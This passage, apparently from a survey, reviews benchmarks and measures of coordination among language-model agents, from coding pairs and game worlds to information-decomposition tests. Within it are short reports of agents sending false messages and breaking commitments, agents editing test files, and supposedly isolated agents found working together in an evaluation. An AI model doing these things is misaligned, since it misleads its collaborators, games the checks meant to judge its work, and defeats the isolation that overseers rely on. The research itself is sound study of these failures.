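With only 50 cases, the order of these causes is uncertain, but the first two account for 37 cases, and in those a lack of communication was mostly not the problem. This fits the finding that messages alone did not raise success. The agents also had difficulty checking each other's promises because neither could see the other's copy. An agent could have given its partner some evidence by pasting the changed lines into a message.

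In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings its own feature, some of this drop could occur without any coordination failure. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed about 69% of the time in teams of two, 57% in teams of three and 47% in teams of four. The observed rates for three and four agents are lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder, but 46 tasks are too few to say by how much.

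### Failures that appear only after merging

A pair in CooperBench can fail simply because one agent wrote bad code. Xia and colleagues designed their test to exclude such cases. They compare three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent sees | What the researchers test |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | The original code | Its change alone |
| Blind | The original code | The same change, merged with the other change |
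| Informed | The other worker's finished edits | Its change on top of those edits |

A test failure counts as interference only when the test passes with each change alone and fails with the two combined. The blind condition reuses the exact changes from the solo condition, so a lucky or unlucky run cannot create a difference between the two conditions.

To get realistic tasks, Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a framework for building websites. The two changes in each pair had edited at least one file in common. A GPT-5-class coding model attempted them in 834 runs, and interference occurred in one run.

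The researchers' first grading procedure had found much more interference. It ran only an agent's own tests on its separate change, but ran both agents' tests on the merged code. If a change broke the other task's test by itself, it therefore looked as if merging had caused the failure. Some agents had also edited the test files. Nearly all the interference disappeared once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests in every condition.

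They then built tasks to provoke interference. While GPT-5.5 wrote code that used one of 12 real Django functions, a script renamed the function, added a required argument or changed the type of its result. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 blind runs. A message describing the finished change rescued 89 of 108 runs (82%).

Xia and colleagues point out that neither 1 in 834 nor 105 in 108 is an estimate of how often agents interfere in practice. The past changes had already gone through human review, which tends to remove incompatibilities, and the researchers excluded pairs that conflicted at the merge. In the constructed tasks, the agent had no way to learn about the change, much like the model in Heng's experiment that could not see the last event, so its near-total failure is weak evidence about its ability. The 82% is more informative because it shows that GPT-5.5 could usually adapt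 its code once it knew about the change.

The third condition produced a similar result. In artificial tasks with four added functions, blind agents failed on exactly as many functions as the script had renamed or given a new argument. Informed agents had no failures of either kind.

These messages were complete and accurate, and they described finished work. Agents working in parallel have to describe code they are still writing, and the false and unanswered messages in CooperBench suggest that this is much harder. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing their success rates would not show how much harder it is.

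### An adjustable need for coordination

Simulated worlds give researchers more control over how much agents depend on one another. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces alem, a survival game in which teams of three explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some targets require two or three agents to act on them in the same step. Others require a handover, in which one agent starts a job and another finishes it before a deadline.

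One setting controls how strict these requirements are. At the easiest level, the handover deadline is 9 to 17 steps, and an agent attempting another role's job succeeds 70% of the time. At the hardest level, the deadline is 3 to 6 steps, the success rate is 10%, and more targets require the whole team. The map and the number of chances to coordinate stay the same, so a drop in score cannot come from a harder map.

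The researchers tested 13 language models, each in teams of identical copies. They scored ordinary tasks and coordination tasks separately, each as a share of the maximum reward. The table shows some results at the hardest level.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
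| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a failure to coordinate. It did twice as well as Gemma-4-26B on ordinary tasks but less than half as well on coordination tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, could hardly play the game, so its coordination score is a poor measure of how well it coordinates. The other models' coordination scores also partly reflect general skill at the game, because a team often has to gather materials and make tools before it can attempt a joint task.

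The 13 models' average total score stayed at about 6% at every level, while the trained agents' total fell from 21.4% at the easiest level to 15.3% at the hardest. Tessera and colleagues conclude that most language models do not coordinate reliably enough for the setting to matter. Few of the models got past the basic achievements, so general difficulty with the game probably explains much of the low average.

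Messages mattered more here than in the coding tasks. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma-4-31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. Gemini's messages often named a joint target, assigned an action to a teammate or set a time, which is the information these tasks require. Measures of statistical dependence between agents (covered in the next section) rose as the designers added roles and joint tasks.

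The agents needed a lot of help to recognise when to coordinate. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.7% on coordination when its prompt contained only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when the prompt also explained the joint tasks and marked their targets.

All six teams that combined different models scored lower on coordination than the average their models achieved when teamed with copies of themselves. The gap averaged 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. The mixed teams may have coordinated worse because their models follow different conventions, as in the light game, but the researchers did not test this directly, and changing which model played which role also affected the results.

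### More agents, or less shared information

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 897 simulated household tasks. Teams of two to four agents had to divide chores, carry out steps in order, take turns with a single knife, or pass objects along using a table. The models chose from ready-made actions such as picking up or slicing an object, so they did not have to control a robot's movements.

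Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. These figures seem to come from the same runs as the main test, where average success was 46.6% and a single model received every agent's observations and chose all their actions. If so, the decline shows that planning for more agents is harder even when one planner has all the information, and it does not measure coordination between separate agents.

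A separate comparison, on 240 tasks with four of the models, shows the effect of dispersed information. The central planner succeeded in 48.0% of tasks. Agents that each had only their own observations and history succeeded in 36.7%, or 39.6% when they could broadcast messages. Splitting up the information therefore lowered success by about 11 percentage points, and messages restored only about a quarter of that.

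Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each plan was legal, meaning that it respected the task's constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 produced legal plans in 96.3% of runs but reached the goal in only 78.5%, so at least 17.8% of its runs respected the constraints but failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the goal in 63.1% of runs but produced legal plans in only 47.2%, so at least 15.9% of its runs succeeded by breaking a constraint. Success rates alone would therefore overstate Haiku's coordination and understate Opus's.

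Among the open models, 54.3% of runs ended because the team ran out of steps or the model did not follow the required format for choosing actions. Removing the images did not lower average success, so poor vision was not the cause.

Performance also depended heavily on the kind of coordination required. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 94.7% of tasks with ordered steps but only 38.1% of tasks that involved dividing chores. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 95.0% of the chore tasks but none of the tasks that required passing objects along.

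### Agents that see only their surroundings

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwarmBench, which is modelled on ants, birds and other animals that act together without a leader. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 patch of a grid around itself. It can send a short unsigned message to agents within that patch, but they receive it a round later, when the situation may already have changed.

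Thirteen models available in May 2025 attempted five tasks: surrounding a moving prey, switching lights in unison, carrying food to a nest, forming a shape, and pushing a heavy block out of an exit. No model did best on all five. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on the pushing task when the block was irregular.

A low group score does not by itself show that coordination failed. In one task, a single agent can carry food to the nest alone, so a team that delivers nothing has a more basic problem than poor coordination. Some agents lost track of the nest because their prompts covered only the last five rounds. Larger groups did worse at this task, probably because the agents got in one another's way.

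Moving the block, by contrast, requires joint effort. Each agent pushes with a force of 2 and uses 1 of it to move itself, so at least five agents must push a block of mass 5 in the same direction at once. A team that moves the block has therefore coordinated its actions, but a team that fails may have either not coordinated or never worked out where to push.

Widening the view from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5 generally improved results on the other four tasks, so a lack of information was part of the problem. Widening it again to 7-by-7 helped little and slightly lowered scores for pushing. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the longer description made it harder for the models to pick out what mattered.

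They also found that an agent's incoming messages often predicted its next action better than its own view did. But the measured features of those messages, such as how many digits they contained, were only weakly related to the group's success. Agents can therefore respond to the messages they receive without bringing the group closer to its goal.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that many supposedly isolated agents had worked together in an OpenAI evaluation. This shows that large-scale coordination can occur, but the investigation provides no success rate or chance baseline.

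### Commitments that a program can check

Many of the CooperBench agents broke their promises or relied on claims they could not verify. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, propose to fix this by making the message a division of work that a program can check and carry out. They tested this approach with two agents in Minecraft.

In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, and agent B sees which of them has to build it. If the job is B's, A should hand over planks. If it is A's, A should hand over the finished table. The agents settle this as follows:

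1. A sends a list of the steps it will take and the steps it wants B to take, in a compact code.
2. B accepts the request or proposes a different division, in which case A revises its plan.
3. A program checks that the two agents' steps fit together, including the item, the quantity and the order of the steps. If they do, the agents have a commitment.
4. A has to deliver the item. B has to do its part only after the program has confirmed that the item is in B's inventory.

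B therefore relies on a verified delivery rather than A's word. The program also checks separately whether the agents kept the commitment and whether they completed the original task.

The main benefit of the compact code was speed. Small Qwen3.5-0.8B models trained for these tasks succeeded in all 128 test cases whether they used the code or ordinary dialogue, but the code cut the median time to reach a commitment by 68.2%, from 7.1 to 2.3 seconds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model that received only examples in its prompt, succeeded in all 768 cases with the code and 766 with dialogue, but generated 2.8 times as much text in dialogue. Since dialogue already succeeded almost every time, these comparisons cannot show that checked commitments prevent failures.

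There is better evidence that longer commitments help. When agents committed to several steps at once instead of deciding again after each stage, success on types of task not seen in training rose from 91.3% to 98.1%. The average number of decisions fell from 2.91 to 1.98.

Agents can keep their commitments and still fail if they commit to the wrong assignment. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave DeepSeek incorrect feedback about who should do the crafting, the agents kept all 403 commitments they formed and completed none of the original tasks. In another test, where the agents had to work out their assignments from written descriptions, 2,181 of the 2,198 failures that occurred after they had formed a commitment came from faithfully carrying out the wrong assignment.

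Checked commitments could therefore help with broken promises, but the agents still need correct information to choose what to promise. The tests also used only two agents, reliable messages and a world that changed only through the agents' own actions. Longer commitments may work less well where conditions change midway, because an agent committed to several steps has more to revise when its information goes out of date.

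## Ruling out habit: tests of whether agents use one another's information

A team can beat chance without observing its surroundings. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battle scenarios for agents trained by reinforcement learning, each agent controls one army unit and sees only part of the battlefield. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number. These agents did as well as agents with normal observations in several scenarios and failed to learn a good policy in only four.

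A policy that plays back a fixed sequence of actions like this is called open-loop. It can be optimal when a game always starts the same way and involves no randomness, as was nearly true of SMAC. These wins show that many maps did not require observations, but the normally trained agents might still have used theirs. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested how well the time step alone could predict a normally trained team's estimates of future reward. For most of an episode, the error was 5–10% of the average estimate, so the estimates hardly depended on what was happening in the battle.

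SMACv2, a new version of the benchmark, draws the units and starting positions at random and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. Open-loop agents learned no good policy on any of its maps. But an agent could win by reacting to its own observations and ignoring what its teammates saw.

Ellis and colleagues added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. When the other agents could never see that enemy, two standard algorithms won only a small share of battles. When all the agents could see it, the algorithms sometimes won nearly every battle. The researchers also had to remove the game's list of currently legal attacks, because agents could use it to infer where enemies were. With the list in place, hiding the enemies made little difference.

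### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues checked whether other popular tests have the same weakness. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory. If memory brings no gain, the agents could do as well by reacting only to what they currently saw. They also measured four kinds of statistical dependence, where H is an agent's history before the current step, O its current observation and A its action:

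- History use, I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), is what an agent's past reveals about its action beyond its current observation.
- Private information flow, I(Hᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ, Oⱼ), is what agent i's information reveals about agent j's action beyond j's own information.
- Simultaneous coupling, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), is how far two actions in the same step go together, given what both agents currently see.
- Directed influence, the average of I(Hᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ) over an episode, is what agent i's past reveals about j's next action beyond j's own past.

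These estimates can be positive by chance. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and counted a dependence as present only if its estimate exceeded the average for the shuffled data. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test.

| Test suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Simultaneous coupling | Directed influence |
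|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple movement and signalling) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robot control) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooking, everything visible) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 (cooking, some information hidden) | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
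| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

All the trained agents used some history, but memory raised the reward in only 16 scenarios. Based on the counts, at most 8 of the 37 scenarios passed all four tests in the table, and MPE was the only suite in which every scenario did. These results come from two algorithms, and a better one might use memory where these did not. Tessera and colleagues say this about Hanabi, where neither algorithm learned to use memory.

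The dependence measures are weaker evidence than the memory comparison. A team with no dependence would exceed the shuffled average about half the time. Because the audit counts a scenario as positive if any agent exceeds that average under any training set-up, a negative result is more informative than a positive one.

A deeper problem with private information flow arises when each agent acts only on its own history, current observation and random draws. A partner can then affect an agent's action only through the history and the observation. The measure controls for both, so its true value is zero, however much the agents rely on one another. Any positive value must come from an incomplete record of the history or from estimation error. Directed influence avoids this problem because it does not control for agent j's current observation, through which i's last action can reach j.

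Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures show dependence, not causation. Two agents that follow the script "left, right, left, right" have a simultaneous coupling of one bit if their observations do not reveal the time. Shuffling their actions destroys the match, so the audit would count this open-loop routine as coupling. Directed influence can also appear between agents that never interact. In the running example, if agent 1 receives its signal one step before agent 2, that signal gives 0.10 bits of information about agent 2's action. The same caution applies to the dependence measures in the survival game alem.

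### Five interventions and their limits

An experimenter can test for influence directly by changing one agent's information and seeing whether another agent's choice changes. The next table shows this test for three teams in the running example. The test reverses one signal and keeps the true state and the other two signals the same.

| Team | All three agree | Agent 2 is right | Agent 2 changes its answer when its own signal reverses | Agent 2 changes its answer when agent 1's signal reverses |
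|---|---|---|---|---|
| All name A whatever they see | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Each follows its own signal | 52% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| All share signals and follow the majority | 100% | 89.6% | 32% | 32% |

Only the last column distinguishes the team that shares information from both of the other teams. Even in that team, agent 2 changes its answer in 32% of rounds, because agent 1's signal decides the majority only when the other two signals differ. A single-round test could easily miss the effect.

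Ellis and colleagues hid the battlefield during training, which tests whether agents can learn the task without observing it. Hiding it from an already trained team tests instead whether that team uses the observation. If nothing changes, the agents may have ignored the observation or had the same information from another source. The synergy measures in the next section help distinguish information that several agents share from information they hold only jointly.

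Replacing a message with one from another episode keeps its usual style and length but breaks its link to the current situation. Suppose agent 2 follows the majority of its own signal and two messages, and the experimenter takes each message from a separate, unrelated round. The agent's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 65%, well below the 80% it would reach with no messages. Deleting messages therefore measures how much they help, and replacing them measures how much the agent relies on them. If a replacement contradicts what the receiver sees, a failure may also come from confusion.

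Replaying one fixed message to several receivers removes any difference between senders. If only some receivers act correctly, the others failed to use the same message. This test cannot show whether a sender would have reworded the message for a particular receiver or answered that receiver's questions.

Swapping an agent's partner shows whether the agent's success depends on whom it works with. A lower score after the swap can mean that the two agents use different conventions or that the new partner is less capable, so the experimenter also needs to know how well the new partner does in other teams.

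Giving the receiver the sender's full context tests whether the message left out something important. If the receiver succeeds with the context but fails with the message, the message either omitted information the receiver needed or presented it in a form the receiver could not use. The full context is a valid substitute for the full-information benchmark only if the receiver can handle the longer text.

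### A worked case

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these interventions. A sender with a broad view of a task writes at most 128 tokens to a receiver with a narrow view. The receiver must then correctly choose both what to work on next, such as a file, and what to do with it, such as reading or editing.

A message M is Bayes-sufficient if the sender's context C contains nothing more about the right decision Z once the receiver has M and its own view X:

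I(Z; C | X, M) = 0.

An ideal receiver would lose nothing by reading such a message instead of the context. Xie and colleagues prove that a limited receiver given only the message may do little better than guess between two options, even on a task it would solve perfectly with the full context.

The next table shows results for the receiver Qwen3.5-9B on four existing test sets, which cover code, stateful tools, function calls and customer service. The larger sender is Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

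| Test set | Decisions | Receiver alone | Full context | Message from a copy of the receiver | Message from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 480 | 63.3% | 29.4% | 56.5% | 77.5% |
| ToolSandbox | 72 | 88.9% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| BFCL | 100 | 98.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 75.0% |
| τ-bench | 72 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 13.9% |

On ContextBench, the larger model's messages helped and the copy's did not, so the presence of a message alone cannot explain the gain. Giving the receiver the full context cut its accuracy by more than half, so it could not use that context well. Accuracy with communication was far higher than with the full context, so the full-context score should not be treated as an upper limit on what communication can achieve.

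On ToolSandbox, where the receiver already did well alone, messages from the larger model lowered the receiver's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Whether messages do harm depends on which models are paired as well as on the task. When GPT-5.4 was both sender and receiver, messages raised accuracy on ToolSandbox from 65.3% to 99.3%, almost matching the 100% it reached with full context.

To study the receivers separately, Xie and colleagues replayed the same messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 to eight models on ContextBench. DeepSeek-R1 made the right decision 73.1% of the time, GLM-5 38.2% and MiniMax-M2.5 only 3.6%. GLM-5 picked the right target 74.1% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 61.3%, so both usually identified where to act but often chose the wrong action. In a similar replay, models often chose to read a file when the expected action was to edit it. Reading before editing can be sensible,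 so some of these errors may reflect a different way of working.

Recoding the information without changing its content lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on τ-bench, 6.0 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, but had no effect on BFCL. A test that replaces messages therefore needs a control that changes only their wording.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is the classic game for testing what happens when agents swap partners. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. The team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card. Good teams therefore give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

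In cross-play, experimenters train several teams separately and then mix their members. The self-play score is the average score of pairs from the same team, and the cross-play score is the average for pairs from different teams. As in the light game, teams that use opposite codes can do well in self-play and badly in cross-play.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) recounts how Hanabi agents that scored well together failed with separately trained partners. Researchers have since used scores from such pairings, called cross-play scores, to judge methods designed to prevent this failure. One method, Other-Play, trains agents not to rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Another, off-belief learning, first trains agents to read past actions only for their literal content. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), Other-Play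 agents scored higher with human partners than agents trained only by self-play.

Cross-play measures how widely a convention works, not whether agents use one another's information. Two agents with a private code may coordinate genuinely, depending heavily on each other's messages, yet score low because the code fails with strangers. A high score may come from a focal point that every agent happens to choose, or from a safe action that needs no partner. To find out whether an agent responds to its partner's information, an experimenter has to change that information.

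Separately trained teams may also be too similar for a demanding test, because they often differ only in the random seed that starts their training. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether methods that succeed when agents from different seeds are paired still work when researchers implement them differently. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) pairs Hanabi agents with simulated human players trained partly on more than 100,000 human games. Its baselines include the language model DeepSeek-R1.

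In Hanabi, players always see their partner's actions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the partner often moves out of view. The agents train with varied simulated partners and learn to estimate where a hidden partner is and what it will do. With 12 unfamiliar partners, they averaged 249 points in an open layout, compared with 166 for the best of six other methods. In another layout, their lead was within the margin of error.

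### Scoring the process as well as the result

A team can also finish a task without its members helping one another. *Who Is Helping Whom?* measures how much teammates rely on each other's actions in Overcooked, a cooking game. Trained agents paired with humans often earned high rewards but relied very little on their partners' actions.

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game for language models that talk to each other. *Beyond Task Success* adds layouts in which either agent could finish the job alone, so cooperation is useful only if it saves effort. It also tracks wasted actions, slow responses and unanswered requests. Across three families of models, teams with high success rates often performed redundant actions and left requests unfulfilled. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting agents to reason about their partner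 improved some of these measures but did not reliably remove the failures.

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the agents in each joint attempt meet the task's requirements by being in the right places, acting at the right time and having the necessary tools. In one of the two games, agents gather resources and make tools under limits on both game steps and real time. The table shows averages over five runs for teams of three GPT-5.4 agents, and lower violation scores are better.

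| Arrangement | Score | Game steps completed | Location violations | Violations from missing tools or earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 809 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| A leader coordinates | 267 | 68 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Agents discuss in turn | 182 | 54 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Messages reduced the violations but also lowered the score. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the time agents spent talking and waiting, which left fewer steps for gathering resources. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 406 for the teams without messages.

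A team can have few violations without coordinating well. Without messages, three Llama-4-Scout agents had location violations of only 0.04 but scored 30. Weaker models often kept gathering wood, which takes little teamwork, while GPT-5.4 attempted harder jobs and had more chances to fail.

### Reacting to a partner or anticipating it

An agent may adjust well to its partner without being able to predict it. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separate the two in 1,000 simulated household tasks. One language-model agent controls a robot and another controls a simulated human. The researchers switched three features on and off in every combination:

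- Agents in the same room can see what the partner is doing.
- Agents in the same room exchange what they know about objects.
- Each agent has to predict the partner's next action before choosing its own.

Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Exchanging object knowledge shortened tasks by about a quarter for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2 but hardly changed their success rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, exchanging object knowledge without seeing the partner lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. The agents were not told where this knowledge came from, and Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model could not connect the changes to its partner's actions.

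Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The table gives success rates with the other two features both off or both on.

| Model | Neither, no prediction | Neither, with prediction | Both, no prediction | Both, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (compressed) | 76.0% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
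| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents left jobs undone because they expected the partner to do them. Prediction also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the partner's possible actions, so predicting may not be the only cause. Each combination ran only once, but a drop in 15 of 16 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance. None of these models is among today's strongest, so the result may not apply to those.

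Two scores separate recognising a partner's action from anticipating it. The lenient score counts a prediction as correct if it matches the partner's current or next action, and the strict score counts only the next. An agent that sees its partner walking to a table and predicts "walk to the table" passes the lenient test without anticipating anything. Under the strict score, accuracy for the type of action fell by 36.5% on average, and the best result with limited views was only 35.4%. Requiring predictions also led agents to mention their partner in 55–100% of planning steps, even as success fell, so frequent mentions of a partner are poor evidence that an agent understands it.

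### Keeping interventions realistic

An intervention may make a team fail only because it creates a situation the team would never otherwise meet. For example, a blank observation or a message about a file that does not exist can confuse an agent that usually uses its information well. Such a failure is poor evidence of how the team normally works.

The best design changes what the sender sees and lets the sender write its own message:

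1. Record an episode up to one decision by the receiver.
2. Change the sender's private observation to another that could have occurred alongside the same view for the receiver.
3. Let the sender write a new message, and give it to the receiver.
4. Compare the receiver's next action with its action in the original episode.
5. Repeat the original episode unchanged, and again with the sender's observation reworded but its meaning intact.

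The last step measures the noise floor, which is how much runs of equivalent set-ups differ. If the receiver changes its action in 40% of the altered episodes and in 25% of the repeats, only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence that it used the new information. Reversing a signal in the running example suits this test because each agent sometimes receives a wrong signal in ordinary rounds.

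Xie and colleagues' replays come close to testing whether a receiver's action follows a change in what the sender saw. Their receivers get messages that a model wrote for the same situation, and the score covers only the next decision. But the replays hold the message fixed and change the receiver, so they measure how well different receivers use information.

The recommended design gives the clearest result for the receiver's first decision after the change. The receiver's action may then alter the world, so later differences could come from that instead of from the message. Experimenters also need to test many situations, because agents may rely on their partners only in rare cases, such as when their own evidence is evenly balanced.

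## Measuring joint information with information decomposition

An experimenter who cannot rerun a team with altered signals may still have a record of what every agent did. Mutual information calculated from this record can show that two agents together predict an outcome, but not whether they repeat the same information or hold complementary pieces of it. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to try to separate repeated from complementary information.

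### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Take two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, such as two agents' reports and the location of a fault. The decomposition divides what the sources reveal about the target into four parts:

- redundant information (Red), which either source provides alone
- information unique to X₁ (Un₁)
- information unique to X₂ (Un₂)
- synergistic information (Syn), which the sources provide only together

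The parts must add up to three mutual informations:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

If Y is a fair bit and both sources are copies of it, each source alone gives 1 bit of information about Y. The two together still give 1 bit, so the whole bit is redundant.

Now let the sources X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ. Whatever X₁ is, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so X₁ alone gives 0 bits about Y, and so does X₂. Together they determine Y, so they give 1 bit, all of it synergistic. The task of checking whether an ordered connector matched the delivered one had this structure.

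Most cases mix different kinds of information. In the running example, one signal gives 0.28 bits about the state and two together give 0.46. A common rule, the minimum rule, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-signal values, so 0.28 bits are redundant, 0.18 are synergistic and none are unique. Synergy doesn't require better decisions or contact between agents, because here a second signal leaves an agent's accuracy at 80% and the agents that hold the signals need never interact.

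### Disagreement over redundancy

The three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a definition of one part, usually redundancy. The others then follow:

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on the best one. Mathematicians have proved that several properties that seem reasonable for redundancy cannot all hold at once. Some researchers first define a quantity other than redundancy, such as unique information in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026).

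This disagreement doesn't show up in the two simple cases, because every definition that allows no negative parts gives the same answer for them. Suppose instead that a repair is safe only when two services are both idle, and each is independently idle half the time. The states of the two services together give 0.81 bits about whether the repair is safe, and each alone gives 0.31. Synergy is 0.19 bits if redundancy is zero and 0.50 bits under the minimum rule. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case, using a third definition based on how much someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone.

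The definitions also disagree when the target is the pair of sources itself. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, Williams and Beer's original measure assigns 1 bit to redundancy and 1 bit to synergy, although it seems natural to say that each source gives 1 unique bit. This matters for teams because one popular test uses two agents' next actions as the target.

### Predicting later states from present ones

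Time-delayed mutual information, I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊ℓ), measures how much information the state at one time provides about the state ℓ steps later. Decomposing it tests whether the agents' present states jointly predict the team's future in a way that no single agent's state does.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each agent's choices look like coin flips, but if the two match in one round, they match in the next, and if they differ, they differ again. An observer who sees both choices in one round can predict with certainty whether the next two will match, but seeing only one agent's choice doesn't help.

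A test known as the practical criterion compares a group-level quantity V with its parts:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ)

In the matching example, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For ten identical agents that all keep repeating one random bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. A positive Ψ therefore suggests synergy, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive because redundancy may be hiding synergy.

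### Ten agents and a hidden total

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to a game that psychologists developed for people. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their sum has to equal a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many players there are, and are told only whether the sum was too high or too low.

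One decision maker who chose all ten numbers could find the target by binary search, halving the remaining range each time, in at most nine rounds. Ten identical agents may never find it, because they may all keep choosing the same number. If the target is 203, they reach 200 when they all choose 20 and 210 when they all choose 21. To reach 203, they have to choose different numbers, for example 21 for three agents and 20 for the other seven.

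Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, with a name, occupation and personality.
- The third prompt added an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them. Riedl names it after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

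For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into high and low. Because a full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, the tests looked at smaller sets of agents or at the group's total error:

1. Pairwise synergy: do two agents' present states jointly predict their next states beyond what either predicts alone?
2. The practical criterion, with the group's error as V.
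3. Triplet information: how well do three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much does the third add to the best pair?
4. Differentiation: do agents differ consistently in how high they guess, or in how their guesses change over time?

Riedl compared the information measures from the original records with those from shuffled records. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept the group's total but broke the link between guesses and individual agents. Another rearranged the rounds to break links over time. A further check used simulated agents that all followed the same binary search and ignored one another.

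### Synergy without alignment

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. Here p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and others' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above baseline | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Triplets predict the next group error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |
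| Differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

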